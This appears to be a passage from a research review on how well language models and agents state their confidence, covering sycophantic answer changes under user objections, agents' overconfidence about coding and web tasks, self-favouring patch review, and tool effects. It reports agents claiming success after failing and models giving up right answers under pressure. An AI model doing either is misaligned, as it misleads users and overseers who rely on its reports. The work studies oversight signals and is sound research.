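| Asks again | −10 | +14 | +15 | +1 |
| Agrees with the model | −10 | +14 | +15 | 0 |
| Objects and supplies a wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −3 | −26 |
| Objects and supplies the right answer | −15 | +9 | +17 | 0 |

When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, yet stated confidence fell by 15 points. Average P(True) appeared unchanged because two large changes cancelled out. It rose by 15 points when the model had corrected an error and fell by 41 when the model had moved away from an answer that the scoring counted as right.

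P(True) was most useful when the user supplied a wrong answer. Where the model gave up a right answer, P(True) fell by 85 points. So Qwen2.5-7B would write the user's wrong answer and then, when asked whether that answer was true, put most of the probability on "false". Its token probabilities gave no such warning, as the AUROC figures show for 195 of these conversations:

| User objects and supplies a wrong answer | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
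|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe, on questions it had not seen | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |

Before the user objected, token probabilities, the probe and P(True) were about equally useful to an overseer. Afterwards, only P(True) remained as useful as before. This result comes from one model on one set of questions, so it's too early to recommend P(True) for every conversation in which a user disagrees. The loss of information in token probabilities makes sense, because a user who writes a wrong answer into the conversation makes those words easier to predict even though they are false.

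*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found the same weakness when models answered multiple-choice questions. Models that switched from a right answer to a wrong one had given the right answer an average probability of 90%, and they then gave the wrong one 92%. Someone who saw only the second probability would think the model was about as confident as before.

### Does another turn make stated confidence worse?

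The two studies seem to contradict each other here. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, Zhang and colleagues found that a persuasive message raised the ECE of stated confidence from 0.436 to 0.582. Tran tested the same model and also drew questions from TriviaQA, but found that ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.375.

The difference in messages probably isn't the main reason the studies' results differed. Tran's messages always proposed a wrong answer, while seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight proposed none. Yet the expected calibration error (ECE) of token-probability confidence rose in both studies, from 0.241 to 0.334 in one and from 0.230 to 0.411 in the other. If the messages had opposite effects on calibration, this error should have risen in one study and fallen in the other.

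A better explanation is that stated confidence started out below accuracy in one study and above it in the other. In Tran's conversations, it averaged 28% when accuracy was 59%, so the model was badly underconfident. Zhang and colleagues' large errors probably reflect overconfidence, which is the usual problem. Accuracy fell after the message in both studies, and if stated confidence stays the same, that increases overconfidence but reduces underconfidence. For example, if accuracy falls from 59% to 44%, the error of a model that always states 90% grows from 31 points to 46, while the error of a model that always states 28% shrinks from 31 points to 16. The second model's calibration appears to improve because it got more questions wrong.

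Tran's model also lowered its stated confidence, to an average of 10%, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew slightly, from 31 to 34 points, even as ECE fell. This can happen because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the average gap but not in ECE. Solving for each gives about 40 points of underconfidence and 9 of overconfidence before the message, and 36 and 2 after it. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore came from the near disappearance of confident wrong answers, which also fits the rise in AUROC from 0.564 to 0.729.

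An average of 28% is strange for a small assistant model, since the stated confidence of such models is usually close to 100%. Tran read the number from a separate confidence field, and he had to discard Llama-3-8B's numbers because they clustered at zero. His prompt or extraction method may have pushed the numbers down. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to ordinary use. If stated confidence is already too high, a message that lowers the model's accuracy will usually make its calibration worse.

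### Confidence under criticism and in debates

Neither study says how much a model's confidence *should* fall when somebody disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues could calculate this in their experiment with Gemma 3 12B, because they told the model how reliable the other opinion was. After choosing between two latitudes, the model saw which one a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy had picked. If the first model has confidence $p$ in its choice and an adviser with accuracy $q$ picks the other option, its confidence should become

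$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

If the model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time, $p'$ is 63%, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Gemma 3 12B switched far too easily when the researchers hid its first answer. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as the formula allows. In the example, a fall that large would leave its confidence at 37% instead of 63%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved its confidence by about the right amount. Simple sycophancy doesn't easily explain this, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement too. Even advice with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance when there are two options, made the model switch more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For advice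 with 70% accuracy, that threshold rose to 96%.

Seeing its first answer made the model less likely to abandon it. After opposing advice, the model switched 39% of the time when that answer was visible and 85% of the time when it was hidden. Its final confidence in its first answer was on average 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. The "underconfidence under criticism" in the paper's title was therefore a net effect only when the answer was hidden, whereas in an ordinary chat the model's earlier answer is visible. Even with its answer visible, the model gave the advice about twice the weight it deserved, but the extra confidence from seeing its own answer more than offset this. The effect of the visible answer on switching disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

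These figures are for token-probability confidence, and the criticism was presented as coming from a model with a stated track record. A user's "that's wrong" comes with no track record, so there is no equally clear standard for how much weight it deserves.

Debates seem to have the opposite effect from criticism. In a 2025 experiment, two models argued against each other and rated their own chances of winning. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides rated their chances at 75% or higher, though the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. When a model debated an identical copy of itself, its average confidence rose from 64% to 75%. When it was told that its chance was exactly 50%, its confidence still rose from 50% to 57%.

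A debating model faces objections in every round, as a challenged chatbot does, but its task is to answer them. Each round also adds more of its own arguments to the transcript, and Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that seeing its own earlier text could raise its confidence. The model may also state high confidence because it is arguing for a side, and announcing a 50% chance would make it a less convincing advocate. The models' private reasoning sometimes differed from the confidence they stated publicly, which gives this explanation some support.

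### Newer commercial models

Larger and newer models can also give up correct answers under very little pressure. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning problems and replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", without ever supplying an answer themselves.

| | Right at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Errors corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Errors corrected |
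|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steady when asked whether it was sure but lost 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 lost more after the question (54%) than after the contradiction (23%). Gemini 3 Pro held up well against both. Ranking the models on either message alone would have been misleading, and other wordings might change the order, since the test used only one wording of each message. The number of errors corrected varied less, with a bare objection fixing at most 18.

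Saadat and Nemzer also asked for a confidence from 1 to 100, but in a separate branch of the conversation, without any challenge, so their results can't show whether confidence changed under pressure. Their calibration score is also misleading, because it adds the stated confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, so an accurate model scores well whatever it states. Gemini 3 Pro got the highest score, 13,795. With 169 right answers and 31 wrong, it would have got $(169 - 31) \times 100 = 13{,}800$ by stating 100 every time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower, but they scored 1,943 and 1,676 points more than they would have by always stating 100. Gemini 3 Pro, the steadiest model under challenge, may therefore have had the least informative confidence of the three.

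Two other tests measured how recent models respond to pressure, but not their confidence. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that, in a tutoring test, GPT-5.2 gave way to authority and social pressure about 16–19% of the time, regardless of how confident the learner sounded. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from four families long scientific problems containing misleading steps and unsupported appeals to authority. Models that were more accurate without this interference sometimes lost more accuracy with it, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to mislead. Errors could also stay hidden for several turns before they affected later work.

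### Asking again as a check

An overseer might ask "are you sure?" hoping that the model will keep a right answer and change a wrong one. Asking politely reveals very little, because the model keeps almost every answer. In Tran's main test, all 81 of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were still wrong after he asked again. The model had corrected two of them by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. Starting a new chat corrected none, which was nearly guaranteed because Tran had the model pick its most probable next token every time. He got similar results with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, where no follow-up that didn't supply an answer corrected more than about 10% of such errors.

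Models change more answers when challenged more forcefully, often for the worse. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 60% to 30% after a bare objection, and GPT-5.2's fell from 67% to 34% after "Are you sure?" An overseer who challenges one of these models is usually better off keeping the first answer. Gemini 3 Pro changed few answers after "Are you sure?", and most of those changes were improvements, so the value of a changed answer has to be tested for each model. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a change can also reveal doubt that was there before the challenge. In that case, the change is a reason to check the answer, even if the new one is no better.

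In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), stated confidence tended to fall over several rounds of persuasion before a model changed its answer, so a drop could serve as an early warning. But models were easier to persuade when they had to state their confidence with each answer in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, including several with GPT-4o mini.

Letting the model withdraw its answer worked better as a filter than Tran's discussion suggests. He told Qwen2.5-7B to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, and it did so for 94% of its persistent errors and 62% of the answers it had got right twice. This failed to repair the errors, as Tran says, but it would leave about 48 answers, roughly 90% of them right, compared with 58% before. The drawback is that the overseer also has to find another source for most of the right answers.

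A user generally has to supply new information to correct a model's error. When Tran inserted a sentence containing the right answer, taken from a reference document, four open models corrected 67–76% of their persistent errors. When the inserted sentence didn't contain the answer, they corrected 2–12%, and one model abandoned 70% of its previously correct answers.

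## How well do agents predict their own success before, during and after a task?

An agent's confidence refers to the outcome of a whole task, which can take dozens of steps. Agents usually expect to succeed far more often than they do, whether researchers ask before, during or after the work. On difficult coding tasks, their estimates are little better than guesses at separating successes from failures. Confidence can rise or fall by tens of points during a task, but these changes predict the result poorly.

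### Before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected agents' estimates of their own success before, during and after a task. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and automated tests checked whether each solution worked.

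The estimates came from a second agent running on the same model as the first. Before the work, this agent read the task and the existing code. During the work, it read the first agent's log so far. Afterwards, it received the finished patch. It could search and read files but not run code. The table gives its average estimate of the chance of success, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
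|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
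| *Actual success* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time but had succeeded only 35% of the time. The other two models were off by 55 and 34 points. None of the estimates made before or after the work did as well as always stating 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The best score was 0.26, from Claude Opus 4.5 when it looked for bugs.

Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, even though the estimating agent had less information, but the evidence for this is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The before and after intervals overlap heavily, and all four include 0.5, so these estimates may not beat guessing. The advantage also applies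 only to ranking, since Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were more overconfident before the work than after it. It's safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch helped surprisingly little.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. In their example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading the patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. The researchers picked this single example, so it illustrates their explanation but gives it little support.

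Whole patches are also hard to judge because a single missed requirement makes them fail. If a patch has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, its chance of meeting all ten is about 60%. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every model tested had a much lower Brier score when rating one disputed requirement than when rating the whole patch. An overseer who knows which requirement matters most may do better to ask the model about that one.

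*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested estimates made before the work on many more but much shorter tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving 1,140 Python problems and attempted the problems separately. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". All the models were still overconfident, but most ranked the problems by their likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

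The researchers turned off reasoning in this experiment, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem before predicting whether it would succeed. The results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

An agent's estimate of its success before it starts a task can reflect how hard the task is, but not how well a particular attempt will go. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that a trained agent predicted from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

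### During the work

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell during tasks that agents went on to solve as well as tasks that they failed, so a drop was not a reliable sign that an overseer should stop a run early to save money. Between the first and last checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%. The estimate fell more on tasks that it solved (46 points) than on tasks that it failed (38 points), the opposite of what an overseer would need. Only Gemini 3 Pro's estimates became better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success as the work went on.

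The estimates rose again when the work was finished, from 17% to 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 47% to 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Little about the last quarter of the work can explain such a large rise, but the material given to the reviewer had changed from a log of unfinished work to a tidy patch.

Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave agents 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. After every tool call (each command the agent ran), they asked the agent to estimate its chance of success. They tested ten models or reasoning settings, half from OpenAI and half Claude. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

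The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which improved the ranking, and then slowly became confident on tasks they would fail. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they looked back at their finished work. But of all ten models or settings, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning ranked tasks significantly better with their final estimate than with their first.

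Newer evidence from web research also suggests that agents predict their success best at the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. The models were Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.60 halfway through and below 0.70 even 90% of the way through.

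If an overseer stopped every run in which the agent's confidence was below 80% at the halfway point, about 68% of the stopped runs would have failed anyway, hardly more than the 62% expected from stopping runs at random. When the same threshold is applied at the end, 95% of the runs below it are failures, but they account for fewer than half of all failures.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak midway signal to changes of direction. On one of the three question sets, 87% of runs included a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5 such changes. An overseer learns little from an agent's confidence in a line of search that the agent later abandons. This explanation is sensible, but the main prompt also made a weak result likely, because agents had to estimate whether their next search would turn up useful information, not whether their final answer would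 be right. Two other prompts, which were about the final answer, produced the same general pattern in Qwen3.5-122B, the only model tested with them.

Midway confidence is useful in some tasks. Three of these models also worked on 89 command-line tasks, where their AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

### Asking the working agent or a separate reviewer

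Claude models became more confident as they worked in one coding study and less confident in the other. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, in the same conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the log.

This could well matter, because a working agent sees its own earlier steps and estimates, and models tend to be more confident in text that appears as their own. The pattern across models also suggests that the cause is something in the set-up rather than a peculiarity of Claude Opus 4.5. All three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested lost at least 20 points between the first and last checkpoints, whereas GPT-4o was the only model tested by Barkan and colleagues whose overconfidence fell substantially.

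But the set-ups differed in other ways that could produce the same result:

- Kaddour and colleagues' prompt told the reviewer to look for signs of confusion in the log, which invites doubt. Barkan and colleagues' prompt told the agent how many tool calls it had used, and that it was being judged on the accuracy of its estimates.
- Barkan and colleagues averaged over all tasks at each step and carried forward the last estimate from runs that had already ended. Their later averages therefore include many finished patches, and in the other study estimates were much higher for finished patches than for unfinished work.
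- The models and the tasks were different. None of the Sonnet models appeared in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

Li and colleagues came closest to a direct test of whether asking separately helps. They compared the confidence Qwen3.5-122B stated while working with the confidence it gave in a separate call, where it judged the log up to that point. AUROC changed in much the same way over the task with both methods, so asking separately didn't fix the poor midway estimates, at least in web research. AUROC measures only ranking, so the comparison doesn't show whether a separate reviewer gives lower numbers on average.

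The contradiction thus plausibly comes from whether the worker or a reviewer was asked, but nobody has isolated that effect. Researchers could settle this by asking the working agent and a fresh copy of the model the same question about the same logs.

Midway through a task, a different model may judge the work better than the model doing it. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's unfinished research logs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1 had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7 judging its own work. By the end, GLM-4.7 did better, at 0.93 to GLM-5.1's 0.81. GLM-5.1 is a newer model and had specific instructions, so those differences may explain its lead midway, rather than its being a separate agent.

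### Do models favor their own patches?

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker might overrate the worker's patches. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on a sample of 25 by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review their own patches and each other's.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex as reviewer | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as reviewer | 91% | 72% |

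Both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, GPT-5.2-Codex by 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 19. A simpler explanation than favoritism is that those patches were better, or at least looked better. GPT-5.2-Codex did solve more of the 100 tasks, 35% against 22%. The sample is small and leaves out Claude, but all four average ratings are far above the success rates, so favoritism can't be the main source of the overconfidence.

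These reviewers saw each patch in a new conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* had models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 write patches and rate them, and found that a model is more lenient when the patch appears in its own earlier messages. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose most for wrong patches. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

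An AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found in ordinary reviews, so the failing patches were probably much easier to recognize. The effect may therefore not be as large on harder tasks. Still, starting a new conversation for the review takes little effort and removes one known source of leniency.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tested a reviewer prompted to find problems, which had to search for edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. On one task, the patch was a one-line fix that turned out to fail. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because it matched the surrounding code. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it found that another function would drop the new field before anyone saw it.

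Instructing the models to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But subtracting the same amount from every estimate would also have improved calibration, so the instruction adds information only if it lowers the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones.

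GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for failing ones, and its AUROC did not improve. A simple recalibration of the ordinary estimates did far better, with an ECE of 0.01, though guessing the overall success rate every time would also score well on ECE.

The other two models' estimates may have become better at separating working patches from failing ones. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and its AUROC rose by 0.06. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 and 16 points, and its AUROC rose by 0.09. The sample had so few successes that these differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

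*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same tension in code review. Reviewers given structured but unchecked evidence about 154 runs by GPT-5.4 caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. Results were more promising when reviewers had evidence from the official tests, which an overseer normally doesn't have.

### What confident approval lets through

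An overseer might accept every patch that the reviewer gives at least a 70% chance. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, the ordinary reviewers gave that much to 72% of the failing patches, and the bug-finding reviewers to 45%. Take 100 tasks of which the agent solves 28, the average for the three models. The other 72 patches fail, and the number of bad patches that get through is

$$0.72 \times 72 \approx 52 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.45 \times 72 \approx 32.$$

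Looking for bugs would therefore stop about 20 more bad patches. But even if both kinds of review accepted all 28 good patches, only 28 of the 80 patches accepted by ordinary review (35%) would work, and 28 of the 60 accepted by bug-finding (47%). The true shares are probably lower, because a reviewer that lowers its estimates will also reject some good patches.

Newer reviewers still miss many errors, even when they can run code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers accepted or rejected each patch without stating a probability.

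| Wrong patches accepted (of 55) / good patches rejected (of 35) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 6% | 47% / 6% | 45% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 6% | 60% / 9% | 49% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 6% | 64% / 20% | 51% / 11% |

With more effort, Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have judged patches using better information, not just more strictly. At high effort it rejected 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort and accepted only one that it had rejected, and it rejected no more good patches than before. Going from low to medium effort helped Claude Haiku 5.5 less, because it caught eight more wrong patches but also rejected five more good ones.

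The acceptance rates may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 "wrong" patches, a later check found that the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test covered. Without those 32, too few patches remain to establish that high effort beats low effort. All the patches had also passed one set of tests, which makes their errors harder to find than those of an ordinary failed attempt. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews code in this way, though their results reflect poorly on this kind of review.

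How much a reviewer helps also depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. If one patch in six is wrong, 83% are good without review, and 91% of those that Claude Opus 5.5 accepts at high effort are good. If half are wrong, only 68% of the patches it accepts are good, up from 50% without review.

### Claiming success after a failure

Many agents never state a probability. They finish with a message such as "your refund has been processed", and the user treats it as certain. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often such messages are false in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models. After each run, a program checked the database to see whether the agent had done what the customer asked.

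The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 36% of these, the agent's last message claimed success, and in 44% it admitted that the task was incomplete or handed the customer to a human. The rest were unclear. The share of failures reported as successes was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 40–50% for the Gemini 3 models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned at length before answering, but it tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

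Those percentages cover only failures. The agents completed most tasks, so they falsely claimed success in about 6% of all runs. Their claims of success were usually true, but the false ones were hard for an overseer to spot.

Other language models were poor at spotting agents' false claims of success. Advani had five models judge whether the agent had completed the task, using several prompts, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false claims from true ones. The judges took confident closing language as evidence of success. Removing the closing message helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, and giving it the full task specification did no better. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but only about 0.69 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

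False claims made up 3% of failures in telephone support, compared with 45% for airlines and 47% for shops. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the phone. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the result, but telephone support is only one kind of task, and other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

### Knowing when to ask

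An agent can also be unsure because the request is vague. If a user asks for "a shirt" without giving a color or size, low confidence in the next step could mean that the search is hard or that the request is incomplete. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from their uncertainty about the request, which they rated from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If the request uncertainty was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask the user for clarification.

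He tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. He scored them with F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were justified with the share of vague requests it asked about. Agents that reported separate confidence numbers had an average F1 of 0.46 in shopping and 0.68 in household tasks, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that reported a single number.

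These gains are less impressive next to an agent that always asks. Such an agent would have an F1 of 0.67, because it would catch every vague request and half its questions would be justified. The new method only matches that score in household tasks and falls well short of it in shopping. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because always asking would be right only half the time. The agents correctly decided whether to ask in 68% of household tasks, which shows that they could recognize many vague requests, but in only 49% of shopping tasks. GLM-4.7 was the exception in shopping, with 72%.

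The agents' confidence in their actions stayed too high however Matsnev asked for it. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across tasks and prompts. Average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% with the extra reporting. The reporting may have distracted the agents slightly, but with about 2,500 runs per method, the drop could also be due to chance.

Matsnev also combined the confidence from every step into one score for the whole run. For GPT-5.1 on household tasks, this score mostly measured the length of the run, because failed runs were longer. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90, but the AUROC rose to 0.94 when he replaced the stated confidences with random numbers. A score based only on the number of steps reached 0.99.

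## Do search and code tools make stated confidence more or less reliable?

Search tools usually make models more accurate, but a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. In one experiment, a small model became more confident in its wrong answers with a search tool and less confident in them with a code interpreter. The tools also changed how often the model was right, which weakens this contrast. Web-browsing agents are usually overconfident on hard questions, although their confidence can help an overseer rank their answers.

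### A small model with two kinds of tool

*The Confidence Dichotomy* reports a pilot study in which Qwen2.5-3B answered questions directly, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in using the tool. For factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the tool was search; for mathematics problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and MATH-500, it was a Python interpreter. The study averaged the model's stated confidence over only the questions it got wrong all three ways, so the three conditions are compared on the same questions.

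The table gives that average, with accuracy on all questions in brackets.

| | Direct answer | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% (16%) | 90% (34%) | 95% (43%) |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% (19%) | 91% (22%) | 97% (27%) |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% (12%) | 92% (4%) | 87% (18%) |
| AIME 2025, code | 97% (16%) | 90% (6%) | 88% (20%) |
| MATH-500, code | 97% (63%) | 91% (49%) | 89% (77%) |

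The researchers attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool provides. A faulty program often crashes and returns an error message, which is evidence of a mistake. A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may take a passage as support because it shares words with the question, or treat having searched as having checked its answer. The researchers acknowledge that code gives only partial protection, since a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

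This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The model used search only for facts and code only for mathematics, so the cause could be the subject rather than the tool. The two kinds of training also followed different procedures. Confidence in the mathematics answers started at 97%, so it had little room to rise. A better test would give the model the same facts through a search engine and through a database query, which the researchers class with code as a "verification tool". It would also need larger models, since the paper tested none above 7 billion parameters.

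Confidence was lower with code but still far too high, averaging 87% on wrong answers. On AIME 2024, the trained code agent had an ECE of 0.692, and its AUROC was 0.489, meaning its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

### Taking accuracy into account

Confidence in wrong answers matters to an overseer, but it doesn't measure overall calibration. Subtracting accuracy from the confidence figures above gives a rough estimate of the model's overconfidence across all its answers, assuming it is about as confident in its other answers as in these shared errors. For the trained versions, this estimate is within about 3 points of the paper's reported ECE.

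| Estimated overconfidence, in points | Direct answer | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 72 | 56 | 52 |
| HotpotQA, search | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| AIME 2024, code | 85 | 87 | 69 |
| AIME 2025, code | 81 | 85 | 68 |
| MATH-500, code | 34 | 43 | 12 |

Prompting the model to use tools gives a cleaner comparison than training it to, because prompting leaves the model unchanged. When prompted, search made the model less overconfident on Natural Questions, where it doubled accuracy, and slightly more overconfident on HotpotQA. The code interpreter made overconfidence worse on all three sets of mathematics problems, because accuracy fell further than confidence. Code appeared to help only after training, when accuracy recovered. The claim that search harms and code helps therefore applies to confidence in wrong answers, but not to overall calibration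 in this experiment.

### Is noisy evidence to blame?

The paper describes its search tool as web search, but the trained model almost certainly searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, because its accuracies match the figures the paper later gives for that setup. The paper attributes the problem to noise in the search results. Wikipedia can be incomplete or irrelevant to a question, but it is much tidier than the open web.

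The paper also tested trained search agents on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, with both the Wikipedia copy and a live web search. Switching from Wikipedia to live search raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 35% to 76% and lowered its ECE from 0.610 to 0.213. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with the web, so its calibration depended mainly on how often the search found the answer. Qwen3-4B's confidence tracked its accuracy more closely. By the same calculation, its average confidence rose from about 71% to 99% as its accuracy doubled from 42% to 85%.

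*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by keeping the documents fixed and changing only the search engine. One engine matches keywords, and the other, a neural model, finds much more of the relevant evidence. With the neural engine, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 15% to 35% and its calibration error fell from 69% to 55%, as the noise explanation predicts. For o3, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%, but calibration error also rose, from 13% to 17%. Better evidence doesn't always improve calibration, especially in a model that was already fairly well calibrated.

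Stated confidence seems to become less reliable when the evidence is harder to use. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) found that agents' calibration errors rose when the documents were in other languages. But their accuracy also fell, which could by itself explain the rise.

Another explanation is that the agent collects support for an answer it has already chosen. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in agents answering difficult questions about Korea. One agent had to identify a television drama from several clues and then find a song from its soundtrack. It settled on the wrong drama early, searched for more about that drama, and returned a song from it. Even if every page it read was accurate, the evidence would still have seemed to support the wrong answer. Matsnev similarly suggests that agents in general tend to justify an action they have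 already committed to instead of criticizing it.

This explanation and the noise explanation could both be right. Better search results would help with noise, but an agent that settles on an answer too early also needs to look for evidence against it. Neither study measured how confidence changed when an agent committed to a candidate answer, so the early-commitment explanation is still a hypothesis.

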